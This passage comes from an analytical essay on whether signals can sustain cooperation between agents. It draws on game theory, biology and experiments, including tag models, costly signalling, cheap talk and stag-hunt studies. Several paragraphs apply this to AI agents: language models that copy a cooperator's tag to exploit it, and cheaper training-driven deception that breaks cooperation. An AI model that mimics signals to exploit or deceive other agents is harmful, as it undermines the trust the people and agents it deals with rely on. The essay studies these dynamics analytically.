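The rates at which agents change tag and behaviour matter as much as the number of tags, though. Suppose a tag consists of ten binary digits, an eleventh digit determines whether the agent helps, and each digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. Agents then change tag and behaviour together about a hundredth as often as they change behaviour alone. For tags to favour cooperators, the recipient of help would have to gain about 200 times what the helper loses. The 1,024 possible tags are of little use if cooperators hardly ever reach a new one.

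The formulas also assume that changes are rare and that payoff differences only weakly affect whom agents copy. If agents change often, defectors with every tag are always present, and a new group of cooperators meets mimics as soon as it forms. Very large populations have the same problem, because small groups of defectors take a long time to die out. In Traulsen and Nowak's simulations, a higher rate of change raised the benefit that cooperators needed.

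AI agents may depart further from these assumptions. In the model, a red defector cannot exploit blue cooperators until a random change gives it a blue tag. A language model can copy any tag by reading it in its partner's message and repeating it in the next one. Suppose a share *e* of agents are newcomers that have a new tag and help anyone who shows it, while all the others copy the tag and refuse to help. The newcomers' average payoff is 3*e* − 1, and the copiers' is 3*e*. If newcomers are 1% of agents, they average −0.97, compared with 0.02 if nobody could copy their tag.

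An exploiter can't copy a cooperator's tag by echoing it if both agents must show their tags at the same moment, because it would need to know the tag beforehand. But an operator that runs many copies of an exploiter can give all of them any tag that one copy has heard. Cooperators can share new tags just as quickly if they can reach each other without exploiters learning the tags too.

Exploiters gain if copying speeds up more than the spread of new tags. If both speed up equally, neither side gains. For example, if a tag protects cooperators for 1,000 meetings and they then need 500 to establish another, they cooperate two-thirds of the time, just as they would if the numbers were 100 and 50. I suspect copying usually speeds up more among agents that talk in ordinary language, because language models can repeat a phrase very easily.

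### When skill at deception evolves

Copying a tag takes little skill, but an exploiter may also have to persuade a wary partner. In Heller and Mohlin's model of deception, the skill to do this can evolve, and any stable population must play efficiently. This result seems to support cooperators, but it doesn't establish that a stable population exists. In a prisoner's dilemma, whether one exists depends on how much fitness the deceiver gives up in order to deceive.

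When an agent deceives a less able one, it knows the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. The victim then responds as well as it can to this false belief. If the attempt fails, each agent sees the other's preferences. A given level of ability lowers an agent's payoff by *k* and gives it a probability *q* of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of *k*/*q* at any level the effective cost of deception.

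Suppose everybody helps in the donation game and so earns 2. A deceiver gets 3 when it succeeds, which happens with probability *q*, and at most 2 when it fails. The ability to deceive lowers its payoff by *k*, so it averages at most 2 + *q* − *k*. It does better than the others if *q* exceeds *k*, that is, if the effective cost *k*/*q* is below 1, the gain from cheating. If the ability lowers the payoff by 0.3 and works a quarter of the time, its effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation survives. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 and cooperation breaks down.

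When cooperation is stable, every agent has the lowest level of ability, since nobody gains by having more. If cooperation isn't stable, no stable population exists, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between a state in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and one in which agents of different abilities coexist and do worse as a group.

A general improvement in signalling could move a population from one condition to the other. If a new training method halves the amount the skill subtracts from an agent's payoff, an effective cost of 1.2 falls to 0.6. Every agent can use the method, but cooperators in a stable population had no use for the skill, so the change affects them only by making exploitation profitable.

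Some features of the model exaggerate the danger. Deception works so completely because victims never learn to discount a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin expect that stable cooperation would survive if deception were weaker. They also treat deceiving others and seeing through them as a single ability, which they admit is a simplification, so the model doesn't cover agents that become better at detecting lies without becoming better at telling them.

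The assumption that undeceived agents see each other's preferences, on the other hand, helps cooperators a great deal. When Heller and Mohlin let agents sometimes fail to see these preferences, cooperation was never stable in games like the prisoner's dilemma, however rare the failures and however much deception reduced the deceiver's payoff. The secret handshake has the same weakness, because it also requires cooperators to know whom they are dealing with.

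Agents that can't see each other's preferences might look at each other's records instead. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies strangers who play a prisoner's dilemma after each sees a few of the other's past choices towards other partners. Earlier theorists had described several ways to sustain cooperation among strangers who meet at random. Heller and Mohlin showed that these generally fail if even a small fraction of agents follow fixed habits instead of choosing what benefits them most.

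The result then depends on the payoffs. Suppose refusing to help gains an agent 1.5 if its partner helps but only 0.5 if its partner refuses. Refusing is most tempting against partners with good records, so an agent that always refuses can receive more help than one with a good record. In such a game, the only stable outcome is that everybody refuses.

Cooperation can last if refusing gains more against a refuser than against a helper and agents see at least two of a partner's past choices. Agents then help partners with no observed refusals, refuse those with two or more, and sometimes refuse those with one. The donation game lies exactly between this case and its opposite, because refusing gains 1 against either kind of partner, so neither result covers it.

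Cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma if records show only how an agent treated partners that cooperated with it. Agents can then refuse to help exploiters without spoiling their own records.

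## The case that it depends on what lying costs

Supporters of the third position think cooperators gain on exploiters only when a false signal costs a liar more than a true one costs an honest sender, and the difference is greater than what the liar saves by not helping. Most of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that signals are free or cost every sender the same, and these supporters think that assumption largely decides the result.

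### The price of a lie

Suppose nearly everyone in the donation game signals cooperation and helps others that signal it. Sending the signal lowers an honest agent's payoff by *kH* and a mimic's by *kM*. An honest agent almost always meets another one, so it earns 2 − *kH*. A rare mimic takes help without giving any and earns 3 − *kM*. An agent that stays silent neither gives nor gets help and earns 0. Mimics therefore do worse than honest agents if

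*kM* − *kH* > 1,

and honest agents do better than silent ones if *kH* is below 2. The 1 is *c*, what a mimic saves by not helping. The value of the help itself drops out of the first condition, because mimics and honest agents both receive it.

| Cost to honest agents | Cost to mimics | Honest agents earn | Mimics earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
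| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

When signalling lowers everyone's payoff by 1.5, honest agents lose three-quarters of what they would otherwise earn and mimics still earn 1 more than they do, so the equal loss doesn't protect them. When signalling takes nothing from honest agents and 1.2 from mimics, mimics earn less than honest agents. In the last row, the signal holds back mimics, but honest agents would earn more by not signalling.

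The condition is easier to meet when few agents signal. If honest signallers make up a share *x* of all agents and mimics a share *m*, mimics with a free signal lead by *x* + *m*, as in the "heron" example. The difference in costs is subtracted from that lead, so with 10% honest signallers and 1% mimics, a difference of 0.11 is enough. But these honest signallers average only 0.19 before the cost of the signal, so *kH* has to be below 0.19 for them to do better than staying silent. The first few cooperators may therefore lose by using a signal that would easily be worth its cost in an established population.

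Making mimics rarer also takes a lower signalling cost than stopping them from lying. An exploiter that cannot turn into a cooperator chooses between lying and staying silent, and if others believe the signal, it will lie as long as *kM* is below 3. In the example where *kM* is 1.2, mimics earn less than cooperators and so become rarer, but each still earns 1.8 more by lying than by staying silent.

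The cost of a lie can come after the signal is sent. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes a 1985 model of such a case by Magnus Enquist. Weak and strong animals compete for a resource without being able to see each other's strength, and each first chooses between two signals that are free to send. A weak animal that signals strength takes the resource from weak rivals without a fight, but strong rivals will fight it. The signals stay honest if a weak animal loses more in those fights than it gains by bluffing.

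Penalties in the donation game work similarly. Suppose other agents catch a mimic in 30% of its meetings, wrongly accuse an honest agent in 5%, and impose a penalty *F* each time. Mimics then lose an average of 0.3*F* per meeting and honest agents 0.05*F*, so mimics fall behind if *F* is above 4. If honest agents were accused as often as mimics, no penalty would put mimics behind.

### Diplomas and peacocks

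The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic for the job market in 1973. Employers want capable workers but cannot observe ability when they hire. Spence assumed that less capable people need more money, time and effort to get an education. Employers can then use education to identify capable applicants, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Penn and Számadó quote his condition that a signal cannot separate applicants "unless the costs of signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability".

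Suppose a diploma raises lifetime pay by 30,000, and a year of study costs a capable student 6,000 and a less capable one 12,000. If the diploma takes three years, the capable student gains 12,000 and the less capable one would lose 6,000, so only capable people study. If it takes two years, both gain by studying, and the diploma no longer separates them. Any length between two and a half and five years separates the two groups. A course of nearly five years does so no better than a three-year course, but it leaves capable students with a much smaller gain.

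Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He treated the ornament as a survival test. A male that survives with a long train must be of high quality, because a poor male would probably have died. Dawkins objected that, by the same logic, evolution should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Population models did not support this version of the principle either. In the models, a female that chose such a male had sons that inherited the burden too, and any advantage to her soon disappeared.

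In a two-page letter in 1977, Zahavi argued instead that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size is less of a burden to a male in good condition. He added that such a display might be honest even if it burdened the male very little. His argument is close to Spence's condition, though no biological journal had yet cited Spence's paper.

Alan Grafen built a mathematical model along these lines in 1990. It requires each extra unit of display to harm low-quality males more than high-quality ones, so low-quality males face what economists call a higher marginal cost. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) sets out his worked example, in which a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival. That chance is *q* to the power *a*, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is his level of display.

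One more unit of display thus multiplies a male's survival by his quality, which is 0.5 for a poor male and 0.8 for a good one in this example. Suppose the extra unit also raises mating success by 40%. The good male's fitness is then multiplied by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, a gain of 12%, while the poor male's is multiplied by 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, a loss of 30%. Good males therefore display more than poor ones, and females can judge quality from the display.

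A good male that displays at level 3 has a survival chance of 0.51, and a poor male that displays at level 1 has a survival chance of 0.50. Their displays reveal which is which, even though in total they give up almost equal fractions of their survival. The poor male stays honest because of the survival he would lose by displaying more.

Grafen presented his model as settling the dispute between Zahavi, who thought signals had to be honest, and Dawkins and Krebs, who thought animals used them to manipulate others. He concluded that Zahavi was right and that honest signalling between animals with conflicting interests necessarily involves waste. John Maynard Smith, an early critic, publicly apologised to Zahavi, and Dawkins revised his own view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

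### Does honesty require waste?

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model does not support the handicap principle. They say it supports the hypothesis in Zahavi's 1977 letter, which they regard as separate and sensible, and is nearly identical to Spence's model. Males in the model display to attract mates, despite the harm it does them, and each stops where displaying more would harm him more than it helped. Penn and Számadó see no reason to call this waste.

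Penn and Számadó also object that Grafen's equations concern only the cost of changing the signal, and so cannot show that honest males must bear a positive total cost. Grafen got a positive total by adding the assumption that the worst males bear no cost. Penn and Számadó grant that this may be realistic but deny that it is part of what makes signals honest.

A later paper provides a general proof. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) consider a sender of quality *q* that wants some amount *z* of a resource, such as food, from a receiver. The receiver does best by giving it the amount *ẑ*. The sender's benefit from the resource is *B*, and *T* stands for everything else that asking for *z* does to its fitness. The sender has no reason to exaggerate if *B* + *T* reaches its peak at *ẑ*. Every smooth *T* with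 this property has the form

*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *ε* is positive. The second term cancels the slope of *B* at *ẑ*, so that a slightly larger request brings no first-order gain. The third makes the total curve downwards, so that *ẑ* is a peak and not a low point. At *ẑ* itself both terms are zero and only *D*(*q*) remains. This is what the signal does to an honest sender's fitness apart from the receiver's reply. It raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak, so it can be negative (a cost), zero or positive (a benefit) without affecting honesty.

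The formula applies when benefits and costs are added together. When they are multiplied, as mating success and survival are in Grafen's example, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial to the sender.

The donation game gives the same result. If signalling raises an honest agent's payoff by 0.5 and lowers a mimic's by 0.8, honest agents earn 2.5 and mimics 2.2. The difference in costs is 1.3, which is above 1, and the negative *kH* does not affect honesty.

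Számadó and colleagues think this helps explain why biologists have so often failed to find the expected costs. Experiments found that the peacock's train, the standard example of a handicap, does not hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster. Such findings count against the claim that honest signals must be wasteful, but they don't show the cost that matters, which is what would happen to a weak peacock that grew a larger train.

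The proof has acknowledged limits. It describes outcomes in which senders are already honest and does not show whether a population would reach one. Some of the "honest" solutions are also useless in practice, because senders of different quality send equally strong signals. And if stronger signals do cost more, and the worst senders incur no cost, honest signals will be costly after all, as Grafen found.

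Defenders of costly-signalling theory can reply that critics have attacked a version few of them hold. In 2014, Grafen himself, with J. M. Biernaskie and J. C. Perry, wrote that the theory's fundamental idea is the potential cost of faking a signal, and they included signals that cost honest senders very little. They also applied the theory to indices, which are signals that nobody can fake because they are physically or logically tied to what they show, and argued that such ties can evolve because dishonesty is costly.

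Számadó and colleagues answer that the word "costly" still misleads people into measuring the costs that honest senders bear. They prefer to speak of trade-offs, since a difference in benefits can keep signals honest just as well as a difference in costs. Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology, since both sides agree that signals stay honest when the costs of lying exceed its benefits. This helps cooperators, because they need not waste resources to earn trust.

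Differences in benefits are easy to add to the donation game. If help is worth *bH* to an honest agent and *bM* to a mimic, mimics do worse when

*kM* − *kH* > 1 + *bM* − *bH*.

Suppose help is worth 3 to an honest agent but only 1.8 to a mimic, perhaps because help is most useful in a project that both partners contribute to. Mimics then earn 1.8 and honest agents 2, even if neither loses anything by signalling. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) describes the standard theory as resting on "differential expense to liars or differential benefits to the honest".

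### Jays, students and microbes

The best-known experiment on signal costs was designed to test the handicap principle, but it relied on a difference in benefits. In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens trained pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages to play a signalling game. Red lights visible only to the sender showed whether the state in that trial was "true" or "false". The receiver watched the sender hop onto one of two perches, then chose a perch itself. It got food only if its choice matched the state.

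In one condition, the sender also benefited when the receiver chose correctly. In the other, the sender did best if the receiver acted as though the state were "true", whether or not it was. The researchers varied how much effort signalling took by making the sender fly loops between perches first.

Számadó and Penn review the results in *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015). Senders were honest regardless of the signal's cost when the birds' interests matched. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if the cost was low and became more honest as it rose. Receivers followed the signals more when the signals were reliable.

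The flights took the same effort in both states, but the rule that equal costs protect no one does not apply here because the sender had less to gain from a lie than from a true signal. Let the reward for being believed be 1 in the "true" state and *g* in the "false" state. A sender signals only in the "true" state if the cost of signalling is between *g* and 1. If *g* is 0.4 and the flights cost 0.6, a true signal brings a net gain of 0.4 and a lie brings a net loss of 0.2. In the donation game, where a successful lie earns more than the truth, the same flights would not keep signals honest.

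Számadó and Penn add that the receivers could not see the flights, whereas Zahavi thought that a signal convinces by being visibly wasteful. The senders also could not choose how much to fly. In theory, they would have been just as honest if the researchers had imposed the flights only in the "false" state, and they would not have had to make them when telling the truth. Számadó and Penn regard the experiment as a proof of concept, since it shows what trained birds learn to do and not how signals evolve. In a later article, *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) themselves concluded that costs can be necessary for honesty "but not in all circumstances".

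*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) separated the two explanations more clearly. In its experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a game in which a sender of high or low quality chose a strong or a weak signal, and a receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to any sender, but the receiver did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest.

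In three of the nine versions of the game, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints and a high-quality sender 200. A low-quality sender who lied successfully therefore lost 300 forints, while a high-quality sender who successfully sent a true signal gained 1,000. In three other versions the switch cost everyone 1,500, and in the remaining three it cost nothing. Within each set of three, the price of the strong signal itself also varied for high-quality senders, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100.

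The difference in cost between honest and lying senders influenced honesty much more than the cost to honest senders did. The versions in which honest senders paid 100 were not the most honest. When liars faced the higher cost, communication was highly honest even if honest senders received money for signalling. This result supports the third position fairly directly, although the researchers set the costs by hand and several versions gave nobody a reason to use the strong signal.

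Many microbes release a chemical and begin to cooperate when enough of it builds up around them. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* simulated this behaviour, letting cooperators produce a basic signal at no cost while liars bore a cost to produce the same one. Liars appeared only where signalling and responding both had very low costs, and even there they were a tiny minority. The simulation assumed this advantage for cooperators, so it shows how effective the advantage is but not how often microbes have it.

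### When honest signals are not worth sending

Honest signalling can leave everyone worse off than no signalling at all. Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, devised in 1991 to illustrate Zahavi's idea, also shows how this can happen. The game is named after an English poet and soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man while dying himself.

*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) describes a game with two players. One player, the donor, has water. The other may or may not be thirsty, and can signal for the water by giving up some of its own chance of survival. Without the water, this second player dies if it is thirsty and has a lower chance of survival if it is not. Giving the water away lowers the donor's chance of survival. The players are relatives, so each also counts part of the other's survival as its own gain.

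In one example, each player gives the other's survival half the weight of its own. Giving away the water lowers the donor's chance of survival from 1 to 0.7. A player that isn't thirsty has a 0.6 chance of surviving without water. Any player that receives water has a chance of 1, minus any reduction from signalling.

A player that asks for water it does not need raises its own survival by 0.4 but lowers the donor's by 0.3, which it counts as a loss of 0.15. It therefore gains 0.25 from the lie, and a signal cost above 0.25 will deter it. The donor will answer a true signal only if the cost is below 0.4, since otherwise too little of the thirsty player's survival is left to save. A signal cost of 0.3 therefore keeps requests honest. The table shows how the donor fares under three policies, counting its share of the other player's survival.

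| Donor's policy | One player in five is thirsty | Half are thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives, no signals | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Gives only on an honest signal | 1.25 | 1.175 |
| Always gives, no signals | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When thirst is rare, honest signalling is slightly better for the donor than always giving water or never giving it. When half the players are thirsty, the donor does better to give water to everyone without a signal. The other player also prefers this, because it always gets water and never gives anything up to signal. Honest signalling would still be stable once established, but both players would be worse off than without it.

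Maynard Smith missed the outcome in which the donor always gives in his original analysis. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested whether agents would find it through reinforcement learning, without a list of strategies to choose from. In most cases the agents learned to give the resource without any signal. This became less common as the payoffs approached the point where giving stops being worthwhile, but it still happened in most cases.

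They conclude that the game gives players no incentive for honest signalling, which seems too strong. They present results for a player that is always thirsty and for one that never is, but the donor can't learn anything from a signal in either case. They report that the probability of thirst does not affect their results, but in the example above it determines which policy is best for the donor. Still, the study is a useful warning that agents may cooperate well without any signal, in which case better signalling adds nothing.

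### Partly honest signals

The conditions so far separate populations where lying declines from populations where it spreads. Real signals may often fall between the two. In a hybrid equilibrium, as game theorists call it, some senders lie some of the time, receivers believe some of the signals, and nobody would gain by behaving differently. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger described these equilibria in 2013 as an alternative to the handicap principle.

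Suppose cooperators receive signals from strangers, of whom 20% are honest and 80% are exploiters. As before, cooperators break even by engaging when a third of the signals are true. Sending the signal reduces an honest sender's payoff by 0.1 and an exploiter's by 0.6. All the exploiters would send it if cooperators always believed it, and nobody would send it if they never did.

In the stable outcome, half the exploiters signal. There are then 40 mimics for every 20 honest senders, so a third of the signals are true. Receivers do equally well by engaging or walking away, and they engage with one signaller in five. A mimic averages 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 = 0, so exploiters gain nothing by lying more or less often. An honest sender averages 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

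Cooperators are ahead here even though the difference in costs is only 0.5. A mimic saves 1 by not returning help, but only when the receiver engages, which happens in a fifth of its meetings. Its average saving is therefore 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 difference in costs. When receivers are sceptical, lying doesn't have to cost as much for cooperators to stay ahead.

This scepticism leaves honest senders much worse off, since they would earn 1.9 if receivers always believed them, and receivers gain nothing on average. The arrangement also fails if cooperators make up more than a third of the strangers, because receivers then do better to engage with every signaller, and mimics profit again. It fails too if signalling reduces everyone's payoff by the same amount. If honest senders and mimics both lost 0.6 by signalling, honest senders would average −0.2 and stop.

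*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) reports simulations of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which populations could end up with either fully honest, costly signals or partly honest ones. They were far more likely to end up with the partly honest ones. There is also some evidence from people. Számadó and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed only partly informative signals.

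Grafen himself later concluded, with Rufus Johnstone, that the ideal of perfect honesty "will almost never be met" (*Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, 1993). One reason is that senders differ in ways other than quality. Számadó and colleagues note that a male close to death may display more than his condition warrants, because he has little future survival to lose. Among butterflies, a harmless species may grow the same warning pattern at least as easily as a poisonous one, in which case the pattern does not distinguish them.

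### When everyone gets better at signalling

An improvement that makes signalling easier for everyone can remove the protection that the signal gave. Suppose signalling lowers an honest agent's payoff by 0.5 and a mimic's by 2, so that in a mostly honest population they earn 1.5 and 1. A new training method then halves both losses. Honest agents now earn 1.75 and mimics earn 2. Mimics gain four times as much as honest agents because their loss was four times as large.

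In this game the honest agents' lead over mimics is *kM* − *kH* − 1. A general improvement in signalling therefore favours honest agents if it widens the gap between the two costs, and leaves their lead unchanged if it lowers both costs by the same amount. Methods that lower the cost of true signals but not of lies favour cooperators, as do methods that help receivers catch and penalise liars. This fits Heller and Mohlin's result that lowering the cost of deception can end stable cooperation.

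Receivers can sometimes restore the gap by requiring more of the signal. If better teaching halved the cost of each year of study in the diploma example, everyone would take a three-year course, and employers could no longer use it to identify capable students. Employers could then require six years, which would cost capable students the same 18,000 that three years used to. Employers and students would be no better or worse off than before, except that capable students would study for three extra years.

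That remedy requires a signal that can be sent in varying amounts, with each additional unit costing liars more than it costs cooperators. Plain announcements don't qualify, because saying "I will cooperate" ten times costs a mimic no more than it costs a cooperator, so *kM* − *kH* stays at zero however fluent both become. Cooperators therefore need another kind of signal, unless something outside the message penalises lying or the agents' interests overlap enough to remove the motive for it. Whether AI agents can have such signals depends on what other agents can verify about them.

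## Do the agents' interests overlap enough for free messages to inform?

People who disagree about signalling often have different encounters in mind. Optimists tend to picture agents that want nearly the same outcome, such as two delivery robots trying not to block each other in a corridor. Pessimists tend to picture something closer to a used-car sale, where the seller wants a high price whatever the car's condition. Messages are free in both cases, but only the seller has a reason to lie. Economists have worked out how much interests must overlap for free messages to carry information, and how much they can then carry.

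### A sender that wants to exaggerate

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm choosing between two jobs for an applicant: a hard one that needs high ability and an easy one that suits low ability. The applicant knows her ability, but the firm thinks high and low equally likely. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one overwhelmed in the hard one, she can tell the truth. The firm can believe her because a wrong placement would hurt her too.

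If the hard job instead pays better, so that the applicant wants it whatever her ability, both kinds of applicant will claim high ability and the firm will learn nothing from the claim. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, the firm then gives everyone the easy job. Less able applicants get 1, the same as if they had told the truth, but able ones get 0 instead of 2, because less able applicants would lie and the firm can't tell the two apart.

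Many dealings fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of them. In its usual worked example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver hears a free message and then guesses the number. The receiver wants the guess to be right, but the sender wants it to be too high by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. For example, the sender might be a contractor's agent that knows how long a job will take and wants the client to budget for a little more time. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the guess and the value that side wanted.

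Suppose the bias is 0.1. Exact reports cannot last, because the sender will add 0.1 to the true number if the receiver takes reports literally, and 0.2 if the receiver learns to subtract 0.1. But the two can keep using a vaguer language, in which the sender says only "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver's best guess is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose number is 0.2 would like a guess of 0.3. It would still like to exaggerate, but it says "low" because that guess is only 0.15 too low, while the guess for "high" is 0.35 too high.

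The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a sender exactly there wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The same reasoning applies to every boundary in a language with more messages, and it makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, the widths add up to

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* has to be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if

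2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The table gives the largest number of messages for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the receiver's average squared error.

| Sender's bias | Most messages possible | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

A sender that wants to shift the guess by a quarter of the whole range can only babble, so the receiver always guesses 0.5. This happens even though the sender would often prefer an accurate guess to a random one. At a bias of 0.01, the seven messages become less precise as the number being reported rises. The lowest covers a range only 0.02 wide and the highest a range 0.26 wide. The receiver can take a low report almost at face value because the sender wants the guess to be higher.

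In this model, agents that already have enough words gain nothing from becoming more articulate. With a bias of 0.1, they can convey only "low" and "high", even if they can use the whole of English. A smaller bias helps both. The receiver's guesses are right on average, so the sender's average loss is always the receiver's average loss plus *b*². At a given bias, both sides therefore gain equally from more informative messages. Moving from babbling to two messages at a bias of 0.1 lowers each side's average loss by about 0.05.

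The receiver's caution can also harm both sides. If the sender reported an exact figure, always exaggerated by 0.1, and the receiver naively believed it, the receiver's error would be 0.1, smaller than its typical error of 0.18 in the stable outcome, and the sender would get exactly the guess it wanted. This may last between people, but not between calculating agents, because the receiver would do better still by subtracting 0.1. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for such bargaining, and they suggest that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

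The model also assumes that both sides know the size of the bias. An agent dealing with a stranger may not know whether it faces a cooperator with no bias or an exploiter with a large one. In that case, it learns less from a cooperator's reports than it would if it knew the cooperator was unbiased.

### Shared words and silence

Babbling is always a stable outcome, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the parties share a language. A listener normally starts from the usual meaning of the words, then asks why the speaker would want them to be believed. On this view, cheap talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe the message, but not because the listener doesn't understand it.

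This gives agents that speak English an advantage over those that Jaques and colleagues trained, whose symbols had no meaning at the start. English-speaking agents don't have to invent a language, so if they fail to communicate, their incentives are more likely to be the cause.

A shared language also lets an agent decline to answer. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm can hire her for a particular task, or as a highly paid manager who chooses the task herself. If she reveals the right task, she gets 2 and the firm gets 5. If she says nothing, the firm's best choice is to make her a manager, and each gets 3. She therefore does best by staying silent, and worst by lying, since the wrong task would give her only 1.

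There is a stable outcome in which she reveals the task, but it requires the firm to treat every possible remark as a claim about one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin think this implausible, because she can say "I won't tell you" and the firm will understand. So an honest agent may still tell its partner little. Improving the agent's ability to express itself would not help the partner here, and might make the agent better at refusing.

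### Announcing a plan

An agent that says "I will cooperate" is describing its own future choice, and its partner's reaction may change that choice. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such announcements. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

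In their example, two colleagues want to eat together and don't mind which of three good restaurants they choose. One says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If the other believes her, he will go there, and she will then want to go there too, so the message is self-committing. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want him to believe the message, so it is also self-signalling, and he has good reason to trust her.

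In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" fails both tests. A player that intends to defect wants to be believed just as much as an honest player does, and being believed gives the speaker no reason to keep its word. As in the donation game, even a listener that believes the message does better by defecting, so talk should have no effect on players that meet once and care only about their own payoffs.

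The stag hunt is a harder case than it looks. In 1990, Robert Aumann analysed a version with the following payoffs, the row player's listed first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The announcement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner is hunting stag gets 9 by hunting stag too and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter that plans to hunt rabbits also wants its partner to believe it. That hunter gets 8 if its partner hunts stag and 7 if its partner also hunts rabbits, so it gains 1 by lying, while the partner that believes it gets 0 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys no information, since every hunter would make it whatever it planned.

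The listener also takes a large risk. If a fraction *p* of those who announce "stag" mean it, following them brings 9*p* on average, while hunting rabbits brings 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). Following is better only if *p* is above 7/8. In the donation game, where a receiver could walk away, engaging was worthwhile if just a third of the senders were honest. Although interests overlap more in the stag hunt, far fewer liars are enough to make following the announcement a mistake.

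Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would still lead both hunters to choose stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether a player chooses its action before or after speaking. Aumann's argument is compelling if the player chooses first. But a player that speaks first may expect its partner to believe the message, and choose stag for that reason.

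Even players who agree that they should coordinate may disagree about how. Farrell and Rabin use the old example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If only one of them announces a choice, both go to that event. If both announce their favourites, the messages conflict and they have to negotiate, which can use up much of the gain from coordinating. Rabin showed that this loss is limited. With enough rounds of talk, in every plausible outcome each player expects at least as much as it would get from the other's favourite arrangement, because it can always give in.

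### What people do

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. Participants played ten rounds in random pairs. In each round, one member of the pair marked a choice on a form that read "I intend to play", the partner saw the form, and both then chose an action. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, including one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Some groups played without messages, and in some the sender committed to an action before writing the message. Others played a prisoner's dilemma with messages.

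| Game | Senders announcing cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, a single free message changed the usual outcome from failure to success. This held for Aumann's payoffs too, where both players hunted stag in 86% of pairs with messages and 17% without. In Charness's counts for that version, 79 of the 89 senders who announced "stag" went on to hunt it. That is 89%, barely above the 87.5% at which following the message becomes worthwhile for listeners on average.

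When senders chose their move before sending a message, the effect of messages mostly disappeared. Only 57% of those who announced "stag" had chosen it. Two of the six groups chose stag almost every time, while two others soon chose rabbit almost every time. The results did not differ significantly from those without messages under the most cautious statistical test, though less cautious tests suggested a small effect.

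The condition in which senders choose before they speak may be the better guide to exploitative agents. When a person speaks before choosing, making a promise can still lead them to keep it. An agent whose training or instructions already determine that it will defect is like a sender who has already chosen, so its announcement deserves less trust.

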